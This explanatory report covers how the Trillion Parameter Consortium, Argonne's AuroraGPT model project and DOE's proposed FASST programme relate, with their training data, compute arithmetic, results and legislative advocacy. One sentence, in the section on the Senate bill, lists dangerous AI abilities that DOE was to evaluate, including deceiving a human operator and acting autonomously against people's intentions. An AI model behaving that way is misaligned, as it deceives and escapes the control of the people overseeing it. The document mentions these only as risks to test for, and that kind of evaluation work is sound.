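# The Trillion Parameter Consortium's Ties to AuroraGPT and the Energy Department's FASST Initiative

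## What the consortium, AuroraGPT and FASST are

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) is an international group of laboratories, universities and companies that work on large AI models for science. AuroraGPT is a project at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, to train and test a series of such models. FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology) was a programme that the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed in 2023 and 2024 to do similar work on a national scale. The three are not parts of one organisation, but Argonne has ties to all of them. It helped to found TPC, runs AuroraGPT and employs Rick Stevens, a computer scientist who helped to design FASST and pressed Congress for a national AI effort led by DOE.

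### Models, tokens and exascale machines

Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Researchers usually measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The "trillion" in TPC's name refers to parameters.

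Those two numbers largely determine how much computation training requires. In its early planning slides, the Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) assumed six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a trillion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens would take roughly 4 × 10^25 operations. An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 calculations a second. Aurora, Argonne's exascale machine, performs about twenty times as many in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI training, and at that speed the job would take a little over three weeks. Real training runs are slower. In slides on AuroraGPT, Foster (2024) assumed about 40 per cent of Aurora's measured speed, at which training would take about eight weeks. TPC's planners also hoped to gather some 30 trillion tokens, and one pass over all of them would take five times as long.

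The amount of computing required is the argument for pooling effort. According to TPC's founding announcement, which the University of Utah reproduced in SCI Institute's *TPC Announced with Founding Partners*, training one state-of-the-art model would take months of dedicated time even on an exascale machine, and only the largest commercial systems were approaching a trillion parameters. The second point is now out of date. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, uses the example of Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes training a model with about a trillion on shared public computers in Europe. Simpson's model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so takes much less computing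 to train than the sum above implies.

DOE's claim to a role in this rests on its laboratories. It oversees 17 of them, a system that grew out of the Manhattan Project. In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (2023), Turk put their workforce at over 70,000 and counted 34 user facilities, which are large instruments and computers that outside researchers can apply to use. Contractors run nearly all the laboratories for DOE. Argonne's contractor is UChicago Argonne, LLC, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, the laboratory's supercomputing centre. Argonne's scientists are therefore not DOE officials, even when they argue for a DOE programme.

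### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

Martin (2024), in *ALCF Resources and Argonne Initiatives in AI for Science*, traced TPC to talks in 2023 among organisations in Europe, Japan and the United States, and called it an "informal, virtual consortium". Its first workshop took place at Argonne in August 2023. The undated planning slides probably come from that meeting, because they mention Llama 2, which Meta released that July, and list a website and an executive committee as still to be set up. The agenda covered both projects from the start, under "AuroraGPT and TPC organizational efforts", but the planners distinguished between them. They wanted clearer rules for dividing work between common efforts, such as preparing data, and "specific model building efforts", such as AuroraGPT and a Japanese counterpart, GPT Fugaku.

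In the announcement of November 10, 2023, TPC set itself three goals:

- to build an open community of researchers who create large generative AI models for science and engineering, and who share methods, tools and insights;
- to start and coordinate projects on a voluntary basis, so that groups avoid duplicating each other's work;
- to create a global network of resources and expertise, partly in order to train the next generation of researchers.

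The announcement describes the Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) as a venue where separate model-building initiatives can collaborate and still keep their own aims. Building a TPC model is not one of the consortium's goals.

Dozens of organisations signed up as founding partners, but only three have seats on TPC's executive committee, with one each: Argonne, represented by Stevens; the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain, by Mateo Valero; and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, by Satoshi Matsuoka. The fullest account of how they run TPC is AIwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025). It is a promotional piece, and AIwire's publisher also put out the press release for TPC's 2025 conference (Tabor Communications, 2025), but there is no obvious reason to doubt it on the basic facts of governance. The executive committee gives strategic guidance,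 shapes policy and oversees membership. A planning and strategy team keeps the calendar, suggests new working groups and helps to organise conferences and hackathons. A technical steering group sets goals for the working groups and looks for overlap between them. Initial terms last 12 to 18 months. Argonne also supplies the executive director, Charlie Catlett, who runs TPC from day to day and also works at the University of Chicago.

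By its own count, TPC has grown quickly. In its first 18 months it went from 150 participants to over 1,400, according to AIwire, although the same article elsewhere puts the figure at over 1,200. By then it had 82 member organisations. *Accelerating AI for Science and Engineering At Scale*, TPC's slide deck for its conference of May 31 to June 3, 2026, lists totals of 2,000 participants and over 100 organisations. It names 89 of the organisations, including 14 of DOE's 17 laboratories. "Participant" is a loose term, because the early counts were of people in TPC's Slack workspace, which takes little effort to join. Martin described Slack as TPC's main place for coordination. A better sign of activity is the European kick-off in Barcelona in June 2024, which drew over 180 people from 17 countries and included sessions of eight working groups on subjects from model architecture to healthcare.

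Membership seems to commit an organisation to very little. It is open to any qualified organisation worldwide, and coordination between projects is voluntary. The founding announcement, AIwire's account and the 2026 deck mention no dues, staff quota or minimum contribution of computing time. The planners did want common policies on sharing jointly made work and a formal process for testing models before release. A binding release rule would be a real obligation, but in November 2023 TPC was still developing its governance and membership procedures, and the later descriptions mention no such rule.

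Those documents also don't show a budget or a grant of TPC's own. Its conferences bring in registration fees and sponsorship. The 2026 deck offers academic, corporate, platinum and foundation levels alongside job-fair tables and lanyards, so these appear to be event sponsorship levels rather than membership fees. AIwire's statement that TPC has the computing capability to create its own foundation models needs correcting. It is based on TPC's members managing nine of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, but those machines belong to the members or their governments, and nothing in TPC's structure lets it allocate time on them.

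AIwire calls TPC an independent organisation. DOE's laboratories are prominent among its members, but its executive committee has a Spanish and a Japanese seat as well as the American one. Outsiders sometimes mistake TPC for a government body. For example, *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) lists DOE as the author of TPC's website in its references.

### AuroraGPT and FASST

AuroraGPT is named after the Aurora supercomputer. Stevens leads the project with Ian Foster, also of Argonne. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes it as a pilot to work out methods that scientists can use to build general-purpose models for research, from the first training run to a usable assistant. Martin said the goal was one trillion parameters. Another summary from the facility gives a range of 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, with about 2 trillion tokens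 of training text for each model. Early press reports such as TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* also called it ScienceGPT. Argonne runs the project with outside collaborators. Its computing time comes through INCITE, a DOE programme that awards hours on the largest machines after peer review, and TPC has no part in that award.

FASST was DOE's attempt to turn work of this kind into a national programme across all 17 laboratories. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, summarised its four pillars as AI-ready data, computing infrastructure, trustworthy models and applications. AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) describes Stevens as one of its architects. Unlike TPC, FASST needed an act of Congress, because its plans called for new money. In September 2024, four months after the official launch, slides from the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) still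 called it "a proposed initiative". It ended soon after the Biden administration did, and the Genesis Mission, a federal AI-for-science effort that dates from November 2025, took its place.

### The order of events

- **2019 to 2023.** Laboratory scientists held seven "town hall" meetings on AI for science, energy and security. Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, counted over 1,300 participants from all 17 laboratories, more than 30 universities and dozens of companies.
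- **May 2023.** At a supercomputing conference in Germany, Intel announced a partnership with Argonne, the computer maker HPE and others to build science models of up to a trillion parameters on Aurora, as reported in AI Business' *Intel, HPE to Develop Generative AI Models*. The same month saw the release of a report that grew out of the town halls, *AI for Science, Energy, and Security*.
- **July and August 2023.** Stevens took part in a briefing on AI for the whole Senate. Taylor (2023), in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*, reported that laboratory staff were drawing on the new report to make their case. TPC held its first workshop in August.
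- **September 7, 2023.** David Turk, the Deputy Energy Secretary, named FASST before the Senate energy committee and said that it drew in part on the laboratories' report, according to Taylor (2023), in *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*. Stevens testified at the same hearing. His written statement proposes a national AI project but contains none of the names FASST, TPC or AuroraGPT.
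- **November 10, 2023.** TPC announced itself to the public.
- **May 7, 2024.** DOE formally launched FASST at an AI exhibition in Washington, an event covered in Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024).

Neither TPC nor FASST was an offshoot of the other. Although TPC officially launched six months before FASST, DOE had proposed FASST by name two months before TPC's announcement, and laboratory staff had been pitching the idea to Congress since at least July. TPC, meanwhile, had already met in August.

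A common origin fits the dates better. TPC's planning slides set out the six themes of the laboratories' workshops, and the planners expected powerful foundation models to drive many of the uses imagined in the resulting report. Stevens was a lead author of that report, and Turk cited it as a basis for FASST. TPC and FASST therefore both drew on plans that the laboratories had been assembling since 2019.

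### Technical work, advocacy and people

The three efforts are connected through technical work, advocacy and people, and each kind of tie calls for different evidence. Technical ties are data, code, evaluation methods or models that pass between AuroraGPT and other TPC members, or that FASST would have taken over. Advocacy ties are shared arguments to Congress and DOE that commercial AI would not meet the needs of science and that the laboratories should build their own. Personal ties are posts and tasks that the same few people hold across the efforts. For instance, Martin described all three efforts in an October 2024 talk and thanked Catlett for the slides on TPC and Stevens for those on FASST.

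Any of these ties can be formal or informal. A formal tie is backed by money, a contract or a seat on a governing body, such as Stevens's seat on TPC's executive committee. The seminar on AuroraGPT that he gave to TPC in 2023 was both a technical and a personal tie, but it was informal, because a seminar doesn't oblige its audience to contribute data, staff or computing time.

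## How AuroraGPT is built and what the consortium adds

Argonne and DOE, not TPC, supply AuroraGPT's money and computing time. Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT: A Foundation Model for Science*, called it an internal project with Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) funding, which a national laboratory can spend on research of its own choosing. The INCITE award covers at least part of the time on Aurora. Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview* gives a start date of March 2024, but this is probably when the funded project began, since TPC's planners were already making arrangements for AuroraGPT in 2023.

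Eight working groups, all with Argonne leaders, divide the work. Most correspond to a stage in making a model: data preparation, pre-training, evaluation, post-training and inference (running the finished model for users).

### From papers to training text

Thakur's data inventory combined general text and code with scientific papers and databases of molecules, genes and proteins. The team aimed for about 100 million papers. In a December 2025 talk, Sam Foreman, who co-leads the training group, said the goal was more than 20 trillion tokens of scientific text and structured data.

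Most papers come as PDFs, so software has to extract their text. Fast tools do well on simple documents, but complex or degraded ones need machine-learning systems that take far more computing. In *AdaParse*, Siebenschuh, Hippe and colleagues (2025) built a system that chooses a tool for each document by weighing the tool's predicted accuracy against the computing it needs. They trained the system on scientists' preferences among the tools' outputs. On 1,000 scientific documents, it processed text 17 times as fast as the best existing tools and was 0.2 per cent more accurate.

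The next problem is duplicates, such as a preprint and the journal version of the same paper. They waste computing and encourage a model to memorise text. The standard method for finding them, MinHashLSH, treats each document as a set of short word sequences and measures how far two sets overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHashLSH condenses each document into a list of numbers and cuts the list into bands. Two documents that share a band are probably near-duplicates. But the method has to keep an index of all the bands it has seen, and the index becomes huge.

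*LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) replaced the index with Bloom filters, one for each band. A Bloom filter is a row of bits. Storing a band sets a few bits to 1, and if a new document's band points only to bits that are already 1, the software marks the document as a duplicate. A filter never misses a band it has stored, but it occasionally reports one it hasn't. With b bands and an error rate of p for each filter, the chance of a false match is 1 − (1 − p)^b, and larger filters make it as small as the user wants. On 39 million academic papers, LSHBloom was 12 times as fast as MinHashLSH and used one eighteenth of the disk space, with nearly the same accuracy. Khan and colleagues calculated that for 10 billion documents it would need 590 gigabytes instead of 46 terabytes.

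Scientific databases need different treatment because a language model takes in text, and a protein record is mostly fields and codes. *Generative AI for Science*, a set of TPC planning slides, describes an early idea for genomics in which each training example would combine an organism's name, a gene's name and function, its DNA sequence and the matching protein, so that ordinary words in a question could lead the model to the data. AuroraGPT's team found that simple templates like this produce a lot of near-identical text, which the model then memorises. The team now has language models write a short account of each record, with instructions to stick to the facts, use every field and take a particular point of view, such as a virologist's or a geneticist's. Thakur gave no measurements for this step.

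Little of this work seems to appear in the longest training run so far. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols et al., 2026) lists the data for AuroraGPT-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The first 7.06 trillion tokens came from two collections by the Allen Institute for AI, and the last 0.7 trillion from mathematics and code collections by NVIDIA. These collections include some academic papers, but all of them are public. The run therefore can't show whether Argonne's own scientific corpus makes a better model, which is one of the questions the project set out to answer.

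### The arithmetic of the plan

At six operations per parameter per token, TPC's planners had budgeted 4 × 10^25 operations for a trillion-parameter model. Foster's slides allow a closer estimate of the training time than the eight weeks given earlier. Aurora trains models on processors called GPUs, each made up of two tiles. The slides list a measured speed of 180 trillion low-precision operations a second for each of the machine's 127,488 tiles, or about 22.9 exaflops (2.29 × 10^19 operations a second) in total. At the assumed efficiency of 40 per cent, the training speed is about 9.2 × 10^18 operations a second. The table applies this speed to the four model sizes that Argonne planned.

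| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on all of Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2.5 hours |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 18 hours |
| 200 billion | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 6 days |
| 1 trillion | 6.3 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 48 days |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 151 days |

The last row follows the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The planners said they were assuming Chinchilla scaling, but their budget allows only about six tokens per parameter. They would have needed three times as much computing to follow the rule. They planned more carefully for delays, expecting a month's worth of exascale computing to take three or four months in practice. They also expected to need perhaps 30 per cent more computing for evaluation and later improvements.

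The times for the small models are hypothetical, because a small model can't make good use of a machine this large. In the simplest arrangement, every tile holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch, which is the text used for one update. AuroraGPT-2B used 3,072 tiles, and each processed two passages of 8,192 tokens, so a batch was about 50 million tokens. With the same load on every tile of Aurora, a batch would be about 2.1 billion tokens, and 2 trillion tokens would provide fewer than 1,000 updates, compared with the more than 154,000 used to train AuroraGPT-2B.

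This conflicts with the rules of the project's computing award. INCITE expects jobs to use at least a fifth of Aurora, or about 2,000 of its nodes, which are computers with 12 tiles each. Foreman and colleagues warned that jobs of that size lead to very large batches, unstable training and bad models. Splitting one model across many tiles can avoid this, but the tiles then have to exchange data constantly.

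### What Argonne has trained

For an early model, the team adapted Meta's Llama 3 design and changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit Aurora, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF). It also rewrote the software that indexes the training data, which cut the time to index 2 trillion tokens from about an hour to two minutes. The team trained the resulting model, AuroraGPT-7B, on 2 trillion tokens using just 64 nodes. ALCF (2025) showed the model's training curve at a hackathon that May.

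*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes AuroraGPT's status on August 3, 2026. The table includes the runs Foreman listed, plus the 7B model.

| Model | Nodes | Tokens so far | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, reference run | 256 | 7.77 trillion | finished |
| 2B, newer software | 256 | 4.67 trillion | finished |
| 7B | 64 | 2 trillion | finished |
| 20B, larger run | 512 | 605 billion (13% of plan) | in progress |
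| 20B, smaller run | 256 | 159 billion (3% of plan) | in progress |
| 80B | 512 | almost none | failed at step 14 |

The largest finished model is thus the smallest of the four that Argonne planned, and the list contains no attempt at 200 billion or a trillion parameters. The gap in computation is even larger, since the trillion-parameter run would take about 400 times as many operations as the 2B reference run, which took more than any other finished run. The work is also behind the schedule in Foster's slides, which listed basic models for images and other data for 2024 or 2025 and advanced ones for 2025 or 2026. These runs are still training on text.

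By the arithmetic above, a 70-billion-parameter model needs less than a day of Aurora's time, so a shortage of computing doesn't explain why the project has none. The nearest attempt had 80 billion parameters. The team tried three optimisers, the methods that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters, and the numbers overflowed within 14 steps each time. The longest attempt used about 6,100 node-hours. In June the team was still asking whether the 16-bit number format or the optimisers were at fault. Foreman later blamed the format as too imprecise for a model this wide, and recommended a slower start and a cap on the size of each update.

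An earlier precision problem was harder to spot because the loss, the usual measure of training error, still fell. But in one set of runs, scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, stayed at about 27 per cent for more than 17,000 steps, barely above the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing. Some of the model's parameters started at exactly 1.0, where the 16-bit format could register only changes of about 0.008 or more. The updates were about 0.000016 each, so rounding erased them all. Once the team kept a more precise copy of the parameters, the 20B model reached 44 per cent within 800 steps.

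By August the 20B model scored about 69 per cent on ARC-Easy after about 440 billion tokens, ahead of both 2B runs that used the newer software. That is respectable for an unfinished run, but it is similar to the score of a small open model. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Intel's researchers also trained on Aurora. One with 1.3 billion parameters scored 70 per cent after 4 trillion tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter mixture of experts scored 75 per cent. The two teams may not have run the test in the same way, so a difference of a point or two means little.

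Intel has also trained a much larger model on Aurora, a mixture of experts with 220 billion parameters, of which it uses only 10 billion for each token. Vooturi and colleagues stopped at 100 billion tokens because they only wanted to show that the method scales. The run took about a fourteenth of the computing used to train AuroraGPT-7B. Still, it shows that Aurora can handle large models of this kind, as training speed scaled with about 90 per cent efficiency on as many as 12,288 tiles.

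### Post-training, evaluation and use

TPC's planners called post-training the least developed part of their plan. AuroraGPT's team follows the usual sequence, training the model first on examples of instructions and good answers, and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. Thakur said the team needed more scientific conversations for this training.

Evaluation is further along, and its methods work on anyone's model. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, set out four kinds of test:

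- Multiple-choice questions check a model's breadth of knowledge quickly and cheaply.
- Open-response problems ask for a worked answer or a program. One set, SciCode, breaks 80 research problems into 338 smaller coding tasks.
- In lab-style experiments, an expert takes a real research problem through all its stages with the model, under the guidance of a proctor. One attempt takes 4 to 12 hours.
- In field-style experiments, software analyses thousands of exchanges between researchers and models during ordinary work.

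For the first kind, 140 Argonne volunteers took part in hackathons to write and check questions from scientific papers. Reviewers had assessed 317 questions by the time of the paper and accepted 254. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 20 per cent of these right, the score expected from guessing among five options, and the 70-billion version got 26 per cent. Cappello and colleagues concluded that the questions were harder than those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They may be, but Llama 3's scores are low partly because the question writers could test their questions on small models such as Llama 3 before submitting them.

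The best-known field-style test was the AI Jam of February 28, 2025. About 1,500 scientists at nine DOE laboratories tried OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest reasoning models on more than 2,800 of their own research problems, with OpenAI staff in the room, and assessed over 15,000 responses. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, a physicist used OpenAI's o3-mini-high to help derive an equation for a previously unsolved model of interacting spins, although the AI made what the physicist called "quite a few errors."

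AuroraGPT wasn't among the models Thakur listed for the day, so the Jam didn't compare it with commercial ones. One stated aim was to help OpenAI and Anthropic improve their models, and another was to learn how scientists would use them. This suggests that the laboratories already regarded commercial models as the best general assistants available. If so, the case for a separate science model has to rest on what commercial developers don't offer, such as training on specialised data, full knowledge of what went into the model, or use on a laboratory's own machines.

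The last of these doesn't require a model built in-house either. In 2025 ALCF launched an inference service that runs open models on Argonne's computers. By September of that year it had handled over 8.7 million requests and offered about 30 models, four of them versions of AuroraGPT. Most of the rest came from companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba, so the service would be useful without AuroraGPT. Woodie (2026), in *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*, reported that scientists from all DOE's laboratories and the Genesis Mission could now use the service, which still offered AuroraGPT. It has the clearest record of use of anything the project has worked on.

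### What TPC adds

The planning slides assign jobs to TPC's members. Chip and computer makers would tune the training software for their machines, national laboratories would prepare data and design evaluations, and universities would help with safety and testing. Each project would still run its own training.

AuroraGPT uses the work of other TPC members, but mostly in ways that don't depend on TPC. Intel supported the team throughout, but it also supplied Aurora's GPUs and had announced its partnership with Argonne before TPC first met. The Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA are also members, and their datasets are public. EAIRA has authors from six institutions besides Argonne, and four of these (MIT, Ohio State, Pennsylvania and the Rochester Institute of Technology) were not on TPC's October 2024 membership list.

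The exchanges that do run through TPC are mainly talks. Argonne National Laboratory's *Presentations* lists one by Robert Underwood, who co-leads AuroraGPT's data group, at a TPC workshop in 2025. It also lists a joint talk in 2024 by two of AuroraGPT's evaluation leaders and three co-presenters, one of them from RIKEN, at a workshop on generative AI for science. TPC also runs a fortnightly seminar series and hackathons, although Thakur didn't credit any part of AuroraGPT to them. Talks can spread methods that other groups could adopt, such as EAIRA, but that is much less than the shared data preparation the planners had in mind.

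TPC hasn't prevented duplication either, although avoiding needless duplication was one of its founding goals. Two of its members, Intel and AuroraGPT's team, were solving many of the same problems on Aurora. Intel's researchers wrote their own training library, called Optimus, while AuroraGPT's team adapted first one open-source package and then another. There may be good reasons to have both, since Intel was concentrating on mixtures of experts.

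The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) could have made a more distinctive contribution through common rules for releasing models. Its planners wanted models that respect human values, privacy and the law, obey the laws of physics where required, give reproducible results and explain their reasoning. They also proposed formal testing before release and expected outsiders to look to TPC for an "exemplar" of it, but the idea may never have got beyond the proposal. AuroraGPT has provided little test of the idea, because when Argonne began serving its versions of the model, only the laboratory's staff and ALCF users could access them.

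## What FASST proposed and who argued for it

When David Turk launched FASST in May 2024, he asked his audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", as Axios reported. AuroraGPT has much the same aim, but FASST's planners wanted about a dozen such models a year and money for the data, computers and staff needed to support them.

### What each part would have paid for

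The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2024) promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" but gave no budget or numerical targets. Stevens, in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, the slides for a talk of May 29, 2024, was far more specific about the four parts:

- For data, the laboratories would turn hundreds of petabytes of scientific results into material for training. The target was 1,000 trillion tokens over five years, when GPT-4 and Llama 3 had used about 15 trillion each by Stevens's estimate. Fusion, cosmology and reactors would supply 100 trillion each, and computer science only 3 trillion.
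- For computing, DOE would buy machines dedicated to AI, so that training didn't take time from its existing supercomputers. Stevens wanted 200 exaflops for training at a few sites and another 200 for running models at about ten. Each figure is roughly ten times what Aurora provides.
- For models, teams would train about a dozen a year, each for a field such as materials, biology, the power grid or nuclear security. One would absorb the scientific literature and manage exchanges among the others.
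- For applications, staff would adapt these models to hundreds or thousands of DOE tasks. They would start at once with open models and swap in better ones later.

The slides also include a schedule by fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | Research hubs | Models for particular fields | Applications | AI computing (exaflops) | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
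| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

This was a sketch, and its numbers don't always agree; another slide, for example, calls for 100 applications. But the data and computing targets are roughly consistent. Stevens expected the first 100 trillion tokens within a few years. A trillion-parameter model could train on those tokens in about three months with 200 exaflops, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed for AuroraGPT. Training on the full 1,000 trillion tokens would take nearly two and a half years, or just under six months on the 1,000 exaflops planned for 2030.

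Stevens warned that slow data preparation would delay everything else. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory later made a similar point to senators, calling data preparation "not the most exciting" part of FASST but the most important.

### The bill and its price

The US Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced on July 10, would have given FASST a legal basis. It would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. The bill required DOE to set up at least eight research centres and give each at least $30 million a year, together at least a tenth of the annual budget. At least another tenth would have gone to training people. Only national laboratories could host the centres, though universities and companies could join their teams.

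The bill's four components match the four parts of FASST. It gave DOE three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and national security, and to research their reliability, safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). It also required a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks, starting with a list of dangerous abilities that included helping to design nuclear weapons, writing malware, deceiving a human operator and acting autonomously against people's intentions. Manchin said the laboratories would verify the safety of new language models, but the bill gave DOE no power to stop a company from releasing one.

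The version of the bill that Manchin reported to the full Senate on November 21, 2024 kept the programme and the eight centres but dropped the $2.4 billion and the $30 million minimum. It named no sum for FASST. Even the original figure was only an authorisation, which permits spending but doesn't provide the money. The US House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act*, a separate bill by Brandon Williams and Suzanne Bonamici, appears to have been cheaper, at $300 million a year, an eighth of the Senate's first figure, according to *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a summary in the AI policy database AGORA.

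The Senate bill does not mention TPC or AuroraGPT, but it required DOE's strategic plan for FASST to be consistent with the laboratories' 2023 report on AI for science, energy and security. The bill counted models with over a trillion parameters as "frontier AI" and required a "foundation model" to have at least tens of billions. The AuroraGPT models that Argonne has finished are too small to be foundation models by that definition.

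### What Stevens told the Senate

In his written testimony of September 7, 2023, Stevens asked why researchers shouldn't just use GPT-4. He said they should use commercial AI as much as possible where it was the best tool and openness wasn't a problem, but he gave three reasons for going further.

His first reason was specialised data. He argued that companies would "never" train their systems deeply on the data that DOE's laboratories hold, some of which was classified, and that DOE had thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had used. His second reason was trust and reliability, because people who run critical systems need to know what a model learned from and be able to check its output. The third was security, because DOE needed powerful models inside protected facilities, where staff could connect them to robotic laboratories and supercomputers.

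Stevens thought this would take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He said the leading AI groups had about 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of models, and few institutions could assemble such teams. Turk also brought up the Manhattan Project that day but said DOE was "not starting from zero" this time because it already had the machines and the workforce.

Stevens also proposed that DOE act as a "trusted neutral party", developing ways to assess the risks of other organisations' models and making them available to regulators.

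Most of this reappeared in FASST, including the partnership between DOE's science, energy and nuclear-weapons programmes, the emphasis on DOE's own data and the work on AI risk. The main change was that the 2024 plan had a separate model for each major field, whereas in 2023 Stevens had stressed that a single foundation model for science could serve hundreds or thousands of applications.

Some of the wording carried over too. Stevens had suggested a network of "AI research clusters" built on DOE's "ecosystem" of computing and research facilities. *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research*, from Murkowski's Senate office, uses almost the same sentence in its summary of the Senate bill. The borrowing may have gone both ways. Turk testified that DOE's mission "requires the best and most powerful scientific tools", and Stevens's slides repeated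 those words eight months later. DOE officials, laboratory scientists and Senate staff were probably all drawing on the same shared text.

### One diagram, three projects

A diagram in the Trillion Parameter Consortium's planning slides, titled "AI Accelerated Post-Exascale Ecosystem", shows data from 15 scientific fields, along with general text and code, flowing into foundation models for open science and for national security. Developers then adapt the models to six kinds of task, such as designing materials or running experiments automatically.

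Stevens used the same diagram to explain FASST. He kept all 15 fields and all six tasks, and added the word "FASST" to the labels for shared software and responsible-AI techniques. Among the sources of text, he changed "social media" to "media" and replaced "laboratory notes" with Data.gov, the government's open-data site. *DOE FASST Overview* (2025), a set of slides sent to a mailing list at Brookhaven National Laboratory in February 2025, still included the diagram.

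A third version of the diagram appears in ALCF's *LLMs on Aurora* (2025), slides for a training event that May. It replaces the open-science models with AuroraGPT, omits the national-security models, and changes "DOE mission tasks" to "downstream scientific tasks". It includes "media" and Data.gov, so Argonne's staff probably adapted it from the FASST diagram rather than directly from TPC's.

The diagram is good evidence that the same people were explaining all three efforts in the same terms, but weak evidence that FASST grew out of TPC. Even in TPC's slides, the tasks were "DOE mission tasks" and the computers belonged to DOE and its nuclear-weapons agency, which would be odd in a diagram drawn for an international consortium. TPC's organisers more likely borrowed it from the laboratories' own planning.

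Stevens's FASST talk reused other material from TPC's slides, including the list of goals for responsible AI. TPC's planners wrote that foundation models "may be able to" generate hypotheses after more research, but Stevens's FASST slide contained the bolder claim that they can. He repeated the planners' prediction that foundation models could drive many of the laboratories' uses of AI, but more cautiously, warning against thinking only about them.

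The Senate bill also uses the diagram's label for the last stage, "tuned and adapted downstream models", word for word.

Stevens's slides present AuroraGPT's eight working groups as an example of the organisation needed to build one foundation model. This makes AuroraGPT a small-scale precedent for FASST, though not formally its pilot project. The slides don't mention TPC by name.

### Public support

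The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held a hearing on advanced computing on September 12, 2024. Stevens didn't testify this time. In the committee's transcript, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), Manchin argued that private companies couldn't replace government research in fields without an established commercial market, such as nuclear security. He also showed a chart of high-quality research papers in which China led the United States in AI by 37 per cent to 13. That chart measures published research and is weak evidence of who has the best models. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures, a witness, told the committee that American companies were "undisputedly in the lead" on models.

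Manchin entered into the record a letter of support from five technology companies: AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and Micron. AMD, HPE and Intel belong to TPC, which ties its membership to the campaign for FASST. All three also had a more direct reason to sign, because the bill directed DOE to buy more computers for AI. HPE and Intel built Aurora, and AMD makes the processors in Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. Arm and Micron, which are not in TPC, had similar commercial interests.

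On the day of the hearing, DOE also asked the public to comment on FASST by November 11. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) later extended the deadline to February 17, 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest". SIIA, a software trade association, backed both FASST and the Senate bill and wanted DOE to collaborate closely with companies. Public Knowledge's *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) favoured public AI infrastructure at every level, and Mozilla (2024) also saw FASST as a possible foundation for "Public AI". Their argument differs from Stevens's because a public alternative could be worth having even if commercial models served science well.

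TPC appears to have taken no position on FASST or the bill. It made no known statement on either and sent no known reply to DOE's request, although respondents emailed their comments and some may never have become public. TPC wrote in its planning slides that governments were already seeking "our input", but on AI regulation, not laboratory funding. The documented advocacy for FASST came from individuals such as Stevens and from organisations that happened to be TPC members.

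### The case against

The most direct criticism came from Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, a reply to DOE's request, Lockwood (2024) pointed out that DOE had set the direction in exascale computing, whereas industry led AI in investment, scale and innovation. With FASST, he wrote, DOE would have to "jump on a train that is already moving".

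In his slides, Stevens acknowledged that industry had overtaken universities as the main source of important machine-learning systems, and he called the United States the clear leader in commercial AI. But he argued that science and national security have needs that companies won't meet. The dispute is therefore about whether his three reasons justify training new models from scratch.

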